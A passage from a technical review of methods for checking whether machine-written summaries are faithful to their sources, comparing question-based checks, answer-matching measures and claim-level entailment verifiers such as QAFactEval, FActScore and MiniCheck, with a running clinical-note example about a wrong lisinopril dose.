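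Later tests on SummEval were less favourable. In *Benchmarking Answer Verification Methods for Question Answering-Based Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch and Roth (2022) found a correlation of at most 0.20 for FEQA, below the 0.25 for ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of words. In *QuestEval*, Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021) built their own version of QAGS and also measured 0.20 on consistency. The systems, articles and raters all differed from those in the original tests, so it is hard to say whether the earlier or later results are more typical.

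QuestEval added the second direction. Its precision is the average similarity of answers to output-derived questions, as in QAGS. Its recall uses source-derived questions and gives each one a weight, so that leaving out a minor detail costs little:

recall = Σ (weight × probability that the summary contains an answer) / Σ weight

Suppose the dose and allergy questions each have a weight of 1 and the other three questions each have a weight of 0.5. If the model gives each question a probability of either 0 or 1 of being answerable from the note, recall is 2.5/3.5, or 0.71, instead of 0.80. Scialom and colleagues used existing news summaries to train a model that sets the weights. They counted a question as important if it could be answered from the human-written summary of the article. A clinic would need its own examples, because the details an editor keeps from a news story don't show which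 details a doctor needs in a note.

The final QuestEval score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). With the learned weights, its correlation with human ratings of consistency on SummEval was 0.42, about twice that of QAGS. But precision alone reached 0.47, so adding recall made the method slightly worse at judging consistency. Adding recall did help with relevance, the rating for whether a summary includes the important information, where the correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.39. This is a good reason to report precision and recall separately, as Nguyen and colleagues do.

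In *QAFactEval*, Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) returned to generating questions only from the output, arguing that questions generated from the source mix up consistency with relevance. They tested several options for each step and kept the best combination. On six collections of summaries, QAFactEval separated consistent from inconsistent summaries with an average balanced accuracy of 77.8%, compared with 68.2% for QuestEval. The 14% improvement they report is the relative gain, equivalent to 9.6 percentage points.

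They then changed one part at a time and measured the result on a separate part of the data.

| Change to QAFactEval | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 77.5% |
| Ask only about named entities, such as people and places | 66.4% |
| Use the weakest question writer | 67.0% |
| Use the weakest question-answering model | 75.7% |
| Compare answers by exact match | 68.4% |
| Compare answers by shared words | 71.7% |
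| Keep questions that the summary cannot answer | 73.8% |
| Do not give 0 when the source has no answer | 72.1% |
| Make both of the last two changes | 67.4% |

The choice of question-answering model mattered least. Choosing named entities worked poorly, probably because a summary contained only three on average, while the other ways of choosing phrases produced more than ten. A program that looked only for people and places would generate no questions for the lisinopril note.

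The best question-generation model wrote long questions, about 17 words on average, that stayed close to the summary's wording, although it was not the most fluent. For example, one summary stated that the pundit Paul Merson was unhappy with Andros Townsend's call-up to the England football squad. When asked the fluent question "What is Paul Merson not happy with?", the answering model replied "he shouldn't have been in the squad", which scored only 0.30 against the expected phrase. A clumsy question that repeated more of the sentence produced the answer "Townsend's call-up", which scored 1.00, because the extra words helped the model find the right place in the article.

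### One language model for every step

An LLM can do all of these steps from prompts, so designers no longer need a separate trained model for each. It can also ask about more than short phrases. Nguyen and colleagues have the model write 6 to 12 questions about the document and 4 to 10 about the summary, including "how" and "why" questions, and rank them by importance. An LLM can also ask simpler questions. A model that can only copy phrases might need "What symptom does she not have?", while an LLM can ask "Does she have a fever?" and answer "No".

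An open model with 32 billion parameters wrote the questions and answers in LongSumEval, and three people checked a sample of them. In that sample, 92% of the questions were about key information and 98% had an answer that the document stated or implied, but only 60% of the question sets covered everything that a summary should address. A summary can therefore get a perfect coverage score and still lack something important if no question covers it.

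Gilhuly and Shahzad (2025), in *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo write three or four yes/no questions about each summary, so that the answers could be compared by exact match, without judgement. The model tended to write only questions whose answer was "yes", so the prompt asked for at least one whose answer was "no" and for an answer key. When the prompt included example questions, the model often copied them, even for an unrelated article.

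Yes/no questions can miss an error. If a clinical note gives the wrong dose of lisinopril, 50 mg, the question "Does she take 50 mg of lisinopril?" exposes the mistake, because the answer is "yes" according to the note and "no" according to the consultation. But "Does she take 20 mg of lisinopril?" gets "no" from both texts if neither mentions that dose, and this counts as agreement even though their doses differ. An open question about the dose would avoid this problem, but the program would then have to decide whether the two answers mean the same thing.

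The answer key also makes a self-test possible. The model writes the key along with the questions, and later answers the same questions from the same summary. A perfect model would always reproduce its key. Across seven summarisation systems, GPT-3.5 Turbo matched its key on 83% to 87% of questions on average. The systems' consistency scores ranged only from 0.79 to 0.83, so they differed by much less than the error in the check. TextRank, which copies two sentences from the article, should have scored close to 1 but scored 0.80.

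The self-test needs no human ratings, so a developer can use it to compare prompts or models before trusting the scores. A more capable model would probably do better than GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the test measures only whether the system can answer its own questions correctly, so a model could get a perfect score without ever generating a question about the dose.

### Questions without an answer

A question is probably faulty if the text it was generated from does not contain the answer. QAGS and QAFactEval discard such questions, and QuestEval also discards questions when the model's answer differs from the expected phrase. Gilhuly and Shahzad keep unanswerable questions and allow "unknown" as an answer. They count "unknown" from both texts as weak agreement, which can inflate the score. Adding "Does she smoke?" to the four output-derived questions about lisinopril would raise the result from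 3/4 to 4/5, although neither text mentions smoking.

If the output answers a question and the source does not, the output has probably added something. Most of these methods then give the question a score of 0, and Gilhuly and Shahzad also count it towards a separate hallucination score. QAFactEval gives 0 even if the model could have guessed a matching phrase. For example, a patient might mention that she once took penicillin, and the note might wrongly record an allergy to it. A model that must answer "What is she allergic to?" from the consultation might choose "penicillin", which would match the note and hide the error. Removing this rule lowered QAFactEval's accuracy by more than five points (see the table above).

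The rule depends on the model correctly identifying questions that the article doesn't answer. In one of Fabbri and colleagues' examples, an article about the rock group Twisted Sister mentioned two shows, and the summary correctly stated that "the band" would perform them. The model labelled the question "Who will perform two shows?" unanswerable, so a faithful statement scored 0. If forced to answer, it would have given "Twisted Sister", which scored 0.80.

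A question written from the source that cannot be answered from the output suggests an omission. If the model answering the questions misses an answer that is there, the output looks less complete than it is. In the human check of LongSumEval, the model returned "no answer" for about a quarter of the questions, and one in eight of those responses was wrong because the text did contain the answer.

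QuestEval and LongSumEval accept any answer to a source-derived question, partly to avoid penalising different wording. Scialom and colleagues give the example of "ACL" and "Association for Computational Linguistics", which share no words. They acknowledge that a summary also gets full credit for a wrong answer. The lisinopril note therefore scores 4/5 for coverage despite its wrong dose.

### Deciding whether two answers match

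If the note had described the cough as lasting "a fortnight" and the consultation had given "two weeks", a good comparison would treat the answers as the same. It would also have to treat "5 mg" and "50 mg" as different, although they look much more alike.

Exact match gives 1 to identical answers and 0 to everything else, so it gets the doses right and the fortnight wrong. Word F1, which QAGS, FEQA and QuestEval use, gives partial credit for shared words:

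word F1 = 2 × shared words / total words in both answers

"Two weeks" and "a fortnight" share no words and score 0, while "5 mg" and "50 mg" share one of their two words and score 0.5. The note would therefore lose twice as many points for a harmless synonym as for a tenfold difference in dose.

A threshold helps only sometimes. With *τ* at 0.6, the half credit for the dose disappears. But if the model's two answers are "5 mg daily" and "50 mg daily", the word F1 is 0.67, which passes the threshold. If the other three answers matched, the note's consistency would be 0.92.

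Other methods try to compare meaning. BERTScore matches the words of two answers using embeddings that reflect the surrounding text. *MOCHA* (Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2020) presents LERC, a model that takes a passage, a question, the expected answer and a candidate answer, and predicts how a person would rate the candidate from 1 to 5. Its training data come from a collection of about 40,000 candidate answers with human ratings.

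Deutsch and Roth used both methods to score pairs of answers from summaries, and rescaled the scores to run from about 0 to 1. In each pair below, the two answers mean the same thing in context, but word F1 gives the pair a score of 0.

| Pair of answers | BERTScore | LERC |
|---|---|---|
| EU / European Union | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| emergency responders / paramedics | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| the child / toddler | 0.38 | 0.45 |
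| Luis Enrique's side / Barcelona | 0.40 | 0.18 |

LERC would probably give some credit to "a fortnight", as it does to "paramedics", but it can still miss a match that depends on outside knowledge, such as who managed Barcelona.

Deutsch and Roth also labelled 600 pairs by hand. On the 200 from FEQA, which compares a summary with its source, word F1 classified 91.0% correctly and LERC 88.5%, a difference that was not significant. On 200 pairs that compared machine-written and human-written summaries of the same news articles, LERC was clearly better, at 88.0% against 79.5%. They attribute word F1's stronger result on the FEQA pairs to copying, because the systems they tested took much of their wording from the article and so there were few synonyms. Word F1 is likely to do worse when an LLM turns a spoken consultation into clinical shorthand, which involves far more rewording.

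A better method of comparing answers did not always improve the whole check. FEQA's correlation with human ratings was 0.20 with word F1 and 0.18 with LERC, a trained scorer. Fabbri and colleagues also found little difference at first, with a balanced accuracy of 71.7% for word F1 and 71.8% for the original LERC. But when they retrained LERC from a stronger language model, accuracy rose to over 77%, which showed that a trained scorer could help if it was strong enough.

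Doses may still be a problem for LERC. In one of their six datasets, Chen and colleagues left out every pair in which both answers were numbers, because unequal numbers were always wrong. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it removed examples from which the model could have learned that 5 and 50 are very different answers. They also wrote 200 difficult pairs of answers, such as "Taylor appreciates Kendall" and "Kendall appreciates Taylor", and LERC scored the better answer higher in 80% of them.

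An LLM can make the comparison too. The judge in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) can accept "the early Polish state" for "Poland", even though the word F1 between them is 0. The judge has 4 billion parameters, and its accuracy differed by 1.4% on average from that of a 235-billion-parameter model. When the two disagreed, the smaller model was usually stricter, rejecting rewordings that were less obvious. In a faithfulness check, this strictness would cause more false alarms than missed errors.

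The benefit of using an LLM to compare answers depends on the kind of answer. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) presents a method for making a model's confidence reflect whether it is right, which includes grouping equivalent answers. When word F1 replaced an LLM for this grouping, the area under the curve changed by at most 0.019 for short answers such as names, but fell by as much as 0.149 for answers in full sentences. An LLM is therefore most useful for comparing answers to the "how" and "why" questions that LLMs have made possible.

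*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) compared automatic matching with human judgements of four models' answers to 300 factual questions. LLMs and embeddings generally agreed best with people, but the threshold for a match could matter as much as the method. In one set of answers, a version of ROUGE was among the good methods with a threshold of 0.1 but only average with 0.3.

These were general knowledge questions, so the results do not show how reliably an LLM distinguishes one dose from another. For clinical notes, a program could compare numbers and units exactly and leave only the remaining words to the LLM. The program would need to convert "a fortnight" to 14 days before it could match the phrase with "14 days".

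## Where question-based checks fail, and checking claims without questions

A question-based check can go wrong before anyone compares answers, because the question may repeat an error from the output. This matters most when the check is meant to show readers where the output is wrong, one of the main reasons to prefer it to a single score.

### Finding the faulty phrase

QuestEval and QAFactEval tie each question to one phrase of the summary, so a low similarity should mark that phrase as the error. *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* (Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett, 2022) tested whether it does, using two collections in which annotators had marked individual faulty words. CLIFF contains summaries by two trained models, BART and PEGASUS, of BBC articles and of CNN and Daily Mail articles. GD21 contains BART's summaries of BBC articles. The test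 sets were small, with 150 summaries from each half of CLIFF and 46 from GD21.

For comparison, they built a trivial baseline, exact match, which flags any noun, number, adjective or pronoun in the summary that does not occur in the article. They also ran DAE, a trained model that checks each grammatical link between words separately. The table gives each method's F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged phrases that were faulty) and recall (the share of faulty phrases that the method flagged). The scores cover only phrases that both question-based metrics examined.

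| Method | GD21 (BBC) | CLIFF (CNN and Daily Mail) | CLIFF (BBC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| DAE | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| QuestEval | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| QAFactEval | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.49 |

Exact match beat both question-based metrics on all three sets. Yet on GD21 the same two metrics were clearly better than the baselines at judging whole summaries, so a metric could judge a summary well without finding the error in it.

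In the lisinopril note, exact match would catch the wrong dose, because "50" does not occur in the consultation. But it would also reject harmless synonyms and miss two swapped doses. These errors make it unsuitable for clinical use, so scoring below it is a poor result for any method.

Kamoi and colleagues also gave QuestEval and QAFactEval an advantage by leaving the words these methods don't examine out of the scoring. Both methods examine only names and noun phrases, but between 24.5% and 28.9% of the faulty words were outside these phrases, mostly prepositions and verbs. For example, if a note said that a patient had stopped lisinopril in March when she had started it, the faulty word would be a verb. QAFactEval's filter for bad questions also discarded about 30% of the phrases QAFactEval should have examined.

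### Errors copied into the questions

One summary in their data read "For the past 15 years, I have been collecting matchbox labels". The article mentioned the matchbox labels but not the 15 years. To test the phrase "matchbox labels", the model wrote the question "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" Because the question includes the unsupported 15 years, a careful model finds no answer in the article, and the check marks the true phrase as false.

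Kamoi and colleagues call this an inherited error. In CLIFF's faulty BBC summaries, 93.1% of QAFactEval's questions contained at least one word of invented content, and another 6.0% contained words that misreported the article but no invented content. For QuestEval, whose questions are shorter, the figures were 44.8% and 3.6%. In the longer CNN and Daily Mail summaries, where errors are sparser, QAFactEval's figures were 11.1% and 34.2%.

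The damage from inherited errors varied a good deal. On CNN and Daily Mail summaries, QAFactEval correctly passed 92.8% of true phrases when the question contained no inherited error, and 65.4% when it contained invented content. On CLIFF's BBC summaries, where nearly every question about a faulty summary was affected, QAFactEval's two rates were nearly equal, at 65.4% and 63.8%, although QuestEval's fell from 56.0% to 30.5%. On GD21, QAFactEval passed just 29.3% of true phrases even without an inherited error, so inherited errors can't be the only cause of the failure.

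A question written from a note can repeat the note's errors. Suppose the check tests whether the lisinopril note describes the right person by asking "Who takes 50 mg daily?" Nobody in the consultation does, so the question has no answer and the check marks a true detail as wrong. Shorter questions contain fewer errors, but they can have more than one correct answer. If the check tests the word "lisinopril" by asking "What does she take?" and the patient had also mentioned ibuprofen, a model could correctly answer "ibuprofen", and lisinopril would look wrong. Kamoi and colleagues show both problems with a summary about floods in Cambridgeshire. A model may reasonably answer "Where was there heavy rain?" with "Norfolk and Lincolnshire", which the article also mentions. It finds no answer when the question mentions flash flooding "in the early hours of Friday", a detail missing from the article.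 A question of medium length gets "Cambridgeshire", but nobody can pick the right length without already knowing which words are wrong.

To test whether better questions would help, the researchers wrote 2,186 of their own for 793 phrases in 150 summaries. For each phrase, they wrote the shortest question that identified it, the longest reasonable one and, where possible, some in between. They then gave these to QAFactEval in place of its automatically generated questions. The human-written questions located errors no better than the automatic ones at any of the three lengths.

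Results did improve when the researchers used the correct label to pick the best question for each phrase, which they take as a sign that a suitable length usually exists. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because choosing the highest of several scores for true phrases and the lowest for false ones would improve even random scores.

Copied errors don't distort the verdict on a whole output in the same way, because only a faulty output has errors to copy. If the question about March became "Since when has she taken 50 mg of lisinopril?", it would get no answer, and the note's score would fall from 3/4 to 2/4. The note should fail anyway, so the lower score wouldn't make the verdict wrong, but the doctor would have to check a date that was right.

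### The argument for testing entailment directly

Kamoi and colleagues conclude that designers should drop the questions and test entailment, meaning whether a reader of the source would infer that a statement in the output is true. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Long questions give the best scores for whole summaries, because short ones are often ambiguous.
2. A long question and its expected answer together contain nearly the whole sentence. Checking that the source gives the same answer is therefore a weak form of checking that the source entails the sentence.
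3. The question-based version adds a step, comparing the answers, which can introduce errors of its own.
4. In return it should at least show where the error is, and it does not do so reliably.
5. An entailment test therefore does the same job with less to go wrong.

The first premise rests largely on tests by Fabbri and colleagues. Their best question-writing model, which produced long questions, reached a balanced accuracy of 77.5%. The same model trained on other examples produced questions of about 10 tokens and reached 74.3%. But the long questions also copied more of the summary's wording, so length may not fully explain the difference in accuracy.

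The second premise is persuasive for extreme cases such as "Who has taken 50 mg of lisinopril daily since March?", which is the sentence from the note with one word replaced. But the two kinds of test did not give identical results. On the six collections of summaries, QAFactEval had an average balanced accuracy of 77.8%, compared with 75.7% for the best entailment model. Combining QAFactEval with an entailment model, with some training on labelled examples, raised the figure to 79.5%. Fabbri and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the two methods pick up different information. The improvement could also come from combining two noisy versions of the same test.

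### How far the problem reaches

All of this concerns output-derived questions. Kamoi and colleagues left out QuestEval's source-derived questions. The model writing those questions never sees the output, so they cannot inherit its errors, but they can still fail to match it. For example, "Since when has she taken 5 mg of lisinopril?" is a valid question about the consultation, but if the note mentions only 50 mg, a strict model may find no answer and wrongly report the date as omitted. Short source-derived questions can also be ambiguous. How often either problem occurs is an open question, which matters for clinical notes, where source-derived questions are most useful.

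LLMs have replaced the trained question writers since 2022, but their questions can still inherit errors from the text they are based on, and a better answering model will more reliably refuse a question with a false premise. Nguyen and colleagues' LongSumEval prompt asks for varied questions about key information but does not discourage repeating other details. They compared their scores with ratings of whole summaries and did not test whether mismatched answers locate the phrase containing the error.

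Nguyen and colleagues had a model revise summaries using the mismatches between answers drawn from the summary and answers drawn from the source, and the consistency scores of weak summaries rose by 28% to 47%. But the same check produced both the corrections and the scores, so the increase is not independent evidence that the corrections were right. An LLM could also reject a question's false premise, for example by replying "nobody, she takes 5 mg", where older models could only copy a phrase or return no answer. Designers could use such replies, but Nguyen and colleagues' prompt permits only an answer or "unanswerable".

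*Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues, 2024) offers a more direct fix. A trained model breaks each sentence into question-answer pairs that cover one relation each and replace everything else with "someone" or "something". For the lisinopril note, the pairs might be "How much does someone take? 50 mg", "What does someone take? Lisinopril" and "Since when does someone take something? March". A person or a model then judges whether the source supports each pair, so no model has to answer the questions. Only the dose pair fails, and a second drug in the consultation causes no trouble because each pair already includes its answer.

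This keeps the form of a question but replaces the answering step with an entailment test, much as Kamoi and colleagues recommended. It needs more pairs, 6.3 per sentence on average, and models still make mistakes with them: GPT-4o's balanced accuracy ranged from 75.7% to 82.4% on the three sets. LLMs also made mistakes when asked to describe each inconsistency in their own words, without questions. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), the best of four large models reached an F1 of 0.67, though newer models may do better.

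### Checking claims instead

A claim check applies the entailment test to short statements:

1. A model splits the output into atomic statements, each with one piece of information. The lisinopril note might become "She takes 50 mg of lisinopril daily", "She has taken lisinopril since March", "She has had a cough for two weeks" and "She has no fever".
2. A model compares each statement with the source and labels it supported or unsupported.
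3. A program combines the labels, usually into the share of supported statements, here 3/4.

The best-known version comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, who built on earlier work that split up claims for fact-checking. They had three LLM systems write biographies and checked them against Wikipedia. Splitting was necessary because sentences often mix true and false content: ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of them combined supported and unsupported facts. The score of a text *y* with a set of facts *A* is:

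score(*y*) = number of facts in *A* that the source supports / number of facts in *A*

Human fact-checkers gave ChatGPT an average score of 58.3%. Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, which estimated a system's average score with an error below 2%.

The score rests on three stated assumptions: whether the source supports a fact is beyond debate, all facts matter equally, and the source does not contradict itself. Biographies and Wikipedia meet these reasonably well, but a consultation may not, since its facts differ in importance and a patient may say 5 mg and later correct it to 10 mg. The score also ignores omissions, so a system can raise it by writing less.

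Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, cover omissions with a second list. Their method gives an LLM two tasks. In the first, it labels every sentence of the summary as free of error or as containing one of several kinds of error, with a short reason. In the second, it receives a list of key facts that the summary should contain, and reports which of them can be inferred from the summary and from which sentences. People supply the list, or an LLM extracts it. Three scores follow:

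- faithfulness = sentences without error / all sentences
- completeness = key facts found in the summary / all key facts
- conciseness = sentences that match a key fact / all sentences

One of the lisinopril note's two sentences is faulty, so its faithfulness is 1/2. If the key facts are the dose, the starting month, the allergy, the cough and the absence of fever, its completeness is 3/5, because the note omits the allergy and gives the wrong dose. Both sentences match at least one key fact, so its conciseness is 1.

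The verifier can be a small model. *MiniCheck* (2024) presents one with 770 million parameters, trained partly on artificial examples. To make one kind of example, GPT-3.5 splits a claim into facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when read together, and then writes a document that includes all the sentences. Removing one sentence produces a nearly identical document that no longer supports the claim. The trained model can check a whole sentence at once with good accuracy, without splitting it into atomic facts. That saves work, but if the model marks "Takes 50 mg of lisinopril daily since March" as unsupported, the doctor still has to find out which part is wrong.

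### Where claim checks fail

Even after a text is split into claims, one claim can combine several facts that should be checked separately. If the model writes "She has taken 50 mg of lisinopril since March" as one claim and only the dose is wrong, the correct date fails too. Cattan and colleagues give the example of a news summary that said a man "died of measles" when the article left the cause of death open. GPT-4o, following FActScore's instructions, kept "The man died of measles" as one claim, so the label "unsupported" does not show whether the death or its cause is in doubt. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that models sometimes make the opposite mistake and accept a claim with several parts when the evidence supports only some of them.

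The number of claims also depends on which model extracts them. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o extracted 22.4 claims per article on average and Gemma-27b extracted 14.0. If one claim failed in each list, the same text would score about 96% with GPT-4o and 93% with Gemma-27b.

A short statement can lose the context that made it clear. If a note reads "Her mother had a stroke. She was 52." and the second sentence becomes a separate claim, a verifier may take "she" to be the patient. The model can restore the context, but every added detail makes the claim less atomic. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes this conflict in its review of earlier work. *MiniCheck*'s method assumes that each sentence makes sense alone, or that a separate step has already rewritten it so that it does.

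Studies disagree on whether splitting text into small claims helps. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) hypothesizes that it helps only when each small claim has its own matching evidence and the verdicts are reliable. That would fit the mixed results of Tamber and colleagues, where checking claim by claim helped a small model but hurt GPT-4o. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature it covers that guarantees that the separate claims preserve the truth of the original.

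Even when every claim is labeled correctly, an evaluator must decide how to combine the labels into a single score. The lisinopril note has three supported claims out of four, so averaging gives it 0.75, but a strict rule, under which one unsupported claim makes the whole note unfaithful, gives it 0. The strict rule matches the usual definition of a faithful summary, and it suits errors as serious as a dangerous dose. But it also makes false alarms more likely. If a verifier wrongly rejects 2% of sound claims, and these mistakes are independent, a note with 30 sound claims has a 45% chance of failing.

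People do not seem to apply the strict rule either. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five open models judge single sentences in four collections of summaries, then compared the results with human labels for the whole summaries. The human labels followed the average of the sentence judgements more closely than the strict rule for all five models on two collections, and for three of the five on the other two. In summaries that people had labelled faithful, a human reviewer checked 78 sentences that all five models had flagged and confirmed 61 as unfaithful. A check that catches every small error may therefore look worse than a lenient one when both are compared with human labels.

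Which text a judge splits into claims can matter more than whether it splits one at all. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, gave judges answers containing only half of a reference answer from the ASQA dataset. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of these as incomplete when it split the answer into claims, and 87% when it split the reference and looked for each claim in the answer. Without splitting either text, but with a rubric that mentioned completeness, it recognised 46.5%. The incomplete answers were artificial, and Zhang's looser labels for 60 items reversed the order of splitting the answer and not splitting. But the large gap between splitting the answer and splitting the reference matches the difference between questions written from the output and questions written from the source.

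### What a question still offers

If a clinical note contains "She takes 50 mg of lisinopril daily" but the dose in the transcript is 5 mg, a claim check labels the sentence unsupported. A question-based check can show "5 mg" beside "50 mg", so anyone can see the difference without medical training or rereading the transcript. It also separates contradictions, where the two answers differ, from additions, where the source has no answer. Many claim checks, including *MiniCheck*, give both the same label. They could also quote the source, but the reader would still have to find the relevant words in the quotation.

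Some indirect evidence suggests that the question form is easy to work with. Trained crowdworkers who judged Cattan and colleagues' question-answer pairs agreed well, with a kappa of 0.72 on the CLIFF summaries, compared with 0.35 for the original annotators, who had highlighted faulty words. The form also helped a model, Gemma 2 9B, whose balanced accuracy fell by 3.3 to 6.3 points when Cattan and colleagues turned the pairs into plain statements. However, they used a smaller model for the rewriting, which may have introduced mistakes. Neither result shows whether a patient or doctor finds errors faster by comparing two answers.

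### Model calls per text

Direct rating in its simplest form needs the fewest calls, but the number of calls depends as much on the design as on the method. The table shows the number of steps in each design, assuming ten questions or claims where their number varies.

| Design | Model calls for one text |
|---|---|
| Direct rating, one reply | 1 |
| G-Eval with repeated sampling | 20 replies |
| QAFactEval, 10 questions | Up to 40 runs of small models: write, answer twice and compare |
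| LongSumEval, both directions | 4, with all questions for one text in a single call |
| Claim check, 10 claims verified separately | 11, including the split |
| FineSurE | 2, or 3 if an LLM extracts the key facts |
| *MiniCheck* | 1 run of a small model per sentence |

Kamoi and colleagues measured ten questions per summary for QAFactEval on CNN and Daily Mail articles; QuestEval generated about 20. The number of checks grows quickly with longer texts and multiple sources. FActScore's biographies contain 26 to 41 facts, so comparing each fact with five passages takes 130 to 205 checks, according to *MiniCheck*.

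Checking ten claims separately against a 3,000-token consultation also requires the model to process 30,000 tokens of source, compared with 3,000 for direct rating. Putting every claim into one call avoids most of this. In Zhang's ASQA tests, splitting the answer and checking its claims in a single call used 16% to 19% more tokens than judging it whole. A small verifier can also save money. The one from *MiniCheck* costs about 400 times less to run than GPT-4, so a clinic could afford to check every sentence of every note.

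## Summaries: the two methods compared

Many studies have tested one of the two methods on summaries, but few have compared both using the same model and the same summaries. An early study that did so found that neither method worked.

### An early test of both methods

Fu, Laskar and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Judges?*, tested both methods with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 on FRANK, a collection of 2,250 human judgements of news summaries produced by older systems. For the question-based check, the model read the summary and wrote one question with an answer of one or two words. It then answered the question from the article, and the score was the word overlap between the two answers, measured as F1. For direct rating, the model read both texts and scored the summary from 1 to 5 without explanation.

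Fu and colleagues reported partial correlations, which measure how closely two sets of scores agree after removing the effect of a third variable. On FRANK, these variables are the system that wrote the summary and the collection that the article came from. Suppose people give two CNN summaries 5 and 3 and two BBC summaries 3 and 1, and a judge gives the same four summaries 5, 4, 1 and 2. The ordinary Pearson correlation is 0.67, mainly because the judge scores CNN summaries higher, as people do. But the judge ranks only the CNN pair in the same order as people, and subtracting each pair's average from its scores leaves a correlation of 0.

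The table gives the partial Pearson correlations with the human labels for overall factuality.

| Method | PaLM-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-based check | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Direct rating | −0.09 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Even the best result, 0.09, accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the human labels. GPT-3.5's ratings had Spearman correlations of 0.33 and 0.37 for wrong verbs and wrong circumstances, but −0.27 for unclear references such as pronouns. The Pearson correlations for all three kinds of error were close to zero, so the Spearman results are weak evidence of any skill.

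The design put the question-based check at a disadvantage. Each question tests only one phrase. The lisinopril note contains four statements, and only the dose is wrong, so a single question about a random statement would miss the error three times in four and give the note full marks. QAGS scores had already matched human ratings more closely when more questions were used. Word F1 is also especially coarse for answers of one or two words, which can only score 0, 0.5, 0.67 or 1.

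Direct rating was also tested poorly. The prompt contained only one worked example, a faithful summary with a score of 5, so the model had no example of a summary that deserved a low score. The prompt also left no room for reasoning, which Tamber and colleagues later requested in their best prompt.

These two prompts, used with models from 2023, gave almost no information about which news summaries were faithful. The result doesn't show which method is better. It also doesn't establish what Fu and colleagues call a fundamental limitation of LLMs, because they tried only one prompt of each kind on the full data. The measure was demanding too, since according to the paper no earlier automatic metric had exceeded 0.3 on it.

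### Six kinds of document

Two years later, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) published a broader comparison, *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*. Their benchmark, MSumBench, includes 1,200 English summaries by eight models of 150 documents, 25 from each of six domains. The table shows the Pearson correlation between each of five methods' faithfulness scores and the human scores. AlignScore, like MiniCheck, is a small trained model that tests whether the source supports the summary. G-Eval and FineSurE both used GPT-4o.

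| Method | News | Medical papers | Reports | Bookings | Meetings | Interviews | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval (questions) | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| AlignScore (entailment) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| MiniCheck (entailment) | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| G-Eval (direct rating) | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
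| FineSurE (sentence labels) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The question-based check, QAFactEval, had the lowest average. It matched direct rating on news, the kind of text it was developed on, and fell furthest behind on government reports. But QAFactEval runs on small models from 2021, while the direct rating method, G-Eval, ran on GPT-4o, so the gap may partly reflect the models rather than the methods. Model size can't be the whole explanation, because AlignScore and MiniCheck are also small and did better, though they are newer than QAFactEval. A fair comparison would need a question-based check built on GPT-4o, which the test did not include.

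FineSurE's lead over G-Eval is less certain than it appears in the table. FineSurE calculates faithfulness the same way as the human score, as the share of a summary's sentences without an error, while G-Eval gives one mark to the whole summary. The figures differ in a second set of results in the same paper, where FineSurE leads by 0.70 to 0.64 with proprietary models but G-Eval leads by 0.68 to 0.64 with open ones. In that set, G-Eval's English figures for faithfulness are identical to its figures for completeness in every domain, so one of the two rows is probably a copying mistake.

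The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of method. Across four LLM judges, the correlation for faithfulness in English ranged from 0.55 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.67 for Qwen 2.5 72B, and no model was best on every criterion.

Before labelling a sentence as faithful or not, the crowdworkers read one argument for each side and a tentative verdict, all written by Llama 3.1 70B. When two experts relabelled a sample, the crowdworkers' labels had a balanced accuracy of 92.8%, compared with 80.1% for an earlier dataset whose annotators had seen only one LLM's opinion. In that earlier dataset, 95% of the wrong labels matched the LLM's suggestion. Showing both sides seems to reduce this problem, but the labels could still favour methods that rely on LLMs.

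### Longer documents

Nguyen and colleagues tested LongSumEval on seven datasets with human ratings, but compared it only with three older question-based metrics, so their results can't show whether question-based checks work better than direct rating. The results do show how much a question-based check depends on the model it uses. On SummEval, LongSumEval had a Kendall's *τ* for consistency of 0.67 with a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.45 with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.57 for QuestEval.

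These figures seem to describe how well the check ranks systems. Every value for SummEval is a multiple of 1/120, as expected when ranking 16 systems, which form 120 pairs. The highest correlation in the study, 0.80 on patents, comes from at most six systems and is not statistically significant. In two of the datasets, a single system wrote all the summaries, so the check had to compare summaries by the same system. Its *τ* was 0.31 for CNN and Daily Mail articles and 0.19 for BBC articles, compared with 0.17 and 0.18 for QuestEval.

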